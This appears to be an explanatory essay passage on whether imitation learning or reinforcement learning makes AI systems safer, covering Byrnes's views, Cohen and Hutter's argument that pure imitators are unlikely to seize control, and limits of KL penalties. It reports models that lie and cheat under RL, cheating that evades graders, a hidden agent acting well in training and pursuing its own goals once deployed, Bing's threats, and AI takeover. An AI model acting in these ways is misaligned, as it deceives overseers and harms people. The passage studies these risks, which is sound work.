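Byrnes describes a different limit in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He argues that a model can copy what a person knows before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the process of learning it. Learning permanently changes the brain, whereas the model's weights are fixed once training ends. He predicts that a model trained only on texts from before the invention of linear algebra would not understand the subject well enough to extend it, even if it received a linear algebra textbook as input. Nobody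 had run this experiment when he wrote.

Some readers replied that a model can write notes to itself and build on them, and that RL could teach it to write more useful ones. Byrnes answered that the same unchanged network would have to interpret those notes from scratch for each token it produced. Neither side has tested how far note-taking can go. If Byrnes is right, developers could still give a model this ability with a separate algorithm that keeps updating its weights, but the ability wouldn't come from imitation.

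Mathematics is a clear test of whether a model has gone beyond the people it learned from, because if it proves a theorem that no person had proved, nobody can have shown it that proof.

Such a proof would show that a system can start by imitating people and still go beyond anything they have done. But a single proof is a smaller achievement than a new field such as linear algebra, so it wouldn't settle Byrnes's prediction about open-ended learning.

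A finished proof also wouldn't show how much of the model's ability came from imitation, because the model could have learned existing mathematics from human text and the skill of combining it from RL. A better test would be to train several models with the same RL but different amounts of human text.

A new proof wouldn't refute Sutton either, because he treats mathematics as a special case. In 2026 he explained that the rules for moving from one proof step to the next are known, and that the proof-checking program Lean can apply them. A robot opening a jar has no such program, so it has to learn from experience what each movement will do.

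### What this means for safety

Byrnes thinks imitation is the main reason current language models seem decent. People who behave kindly in the texts a model learns from are seldom hiding a plan to betray someone, so a model that copies them usually isn't either.

Byrnes expects reinforcement learning (RL) to erode this. RL from human feedback removes a lot of rude or incoherent behaviour, but it can't distinguish a model that is reliably decent from one that is decent only until it could gain by acting otherwise. RL with checkable answers rewards success however the model achieves it, which can favour cheating. He cites users' reports that models trained this way lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He believes a future system that learned entirely by RL would be ruthless unless someone worked out how to build concern for people into its reward.

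His estimates of how these behaviours change are based on his own judgement, not measurements. He also acknowledges that some early RL tasks had fixable bugs that let models pass by cheating. RL can also penalise cheating, but if graders catch only obvious cheating, the penalty may teach a model to cheat less obviously. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether graders can detect cheating.

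Imitating people doesn't guarantee decent behavior either. Human text includes fraud, cruelty and stories about murderous machines. Byrnes himself mentions the death threats made by an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced AI that only imitates people is unlikely to take control of humanity and let everyone die, because it should be good at imitation. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an AI that behaved this way would be a very poor imitation of a person.

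Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments for the opposite view. One is that a model able to imitate human planning must contain a planner, which could decide to seize power. They answer that imitating people requires only the limited planning that people do, and that even if the planner produced a dangerous plan, the rest of the model would not necessarily carry it out.

Another argument is that a hidden agent within the network could imitate people during training, then pursue its own goals once the model was in use. Cohen and Hutter reply that nothing in the training would teach such an agent that its choices affect a world beyond the current prediction. Its only useful function during training would be to let the imitating part of the network run. A simpler component that always allowed this would work just as well, so training would tend to replace the agent with one. They don't consider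 this last point conclusive, because it depends on the network's design.

Their main argument also has weaknesses. Nobody has had total power over humanity, so there is no record of what a person would do with it. A company could also run millions of copies of an imitator at great speed, and no human has ever been in that situation. A good imitation of a dishonest person could do a lot of harm without causing extinction. Even if pure imitators are safe, models that have also had RL may not be. Cohen and Hutter consider long-term planning agents trained by RL much more dangerous and want regulators to restrict them separately.

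Developers often try to combine the two approaches by using RL while penalising a model for moving too far from its pretrained version. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can't reliably control an advanced RL agent. If the pretrained model gives an action a probability p, an agent that always takes that action receives a penalty proportional to log(1/p), so the penalty is larger for less probable actions.

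For a dangerous action in a familiar situation, the pretrained model may predict with high confidence that a person would refuse. If it gives the action a probability of one in a million, the penalty is about 13.8 units. In an unfamiliar situation, the prediction may be less certain, and a probability of one in ten for the same action lowers the penalty to 2.3. The better the model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty, the less this penalty restrains the agent in situations that no human has faced.
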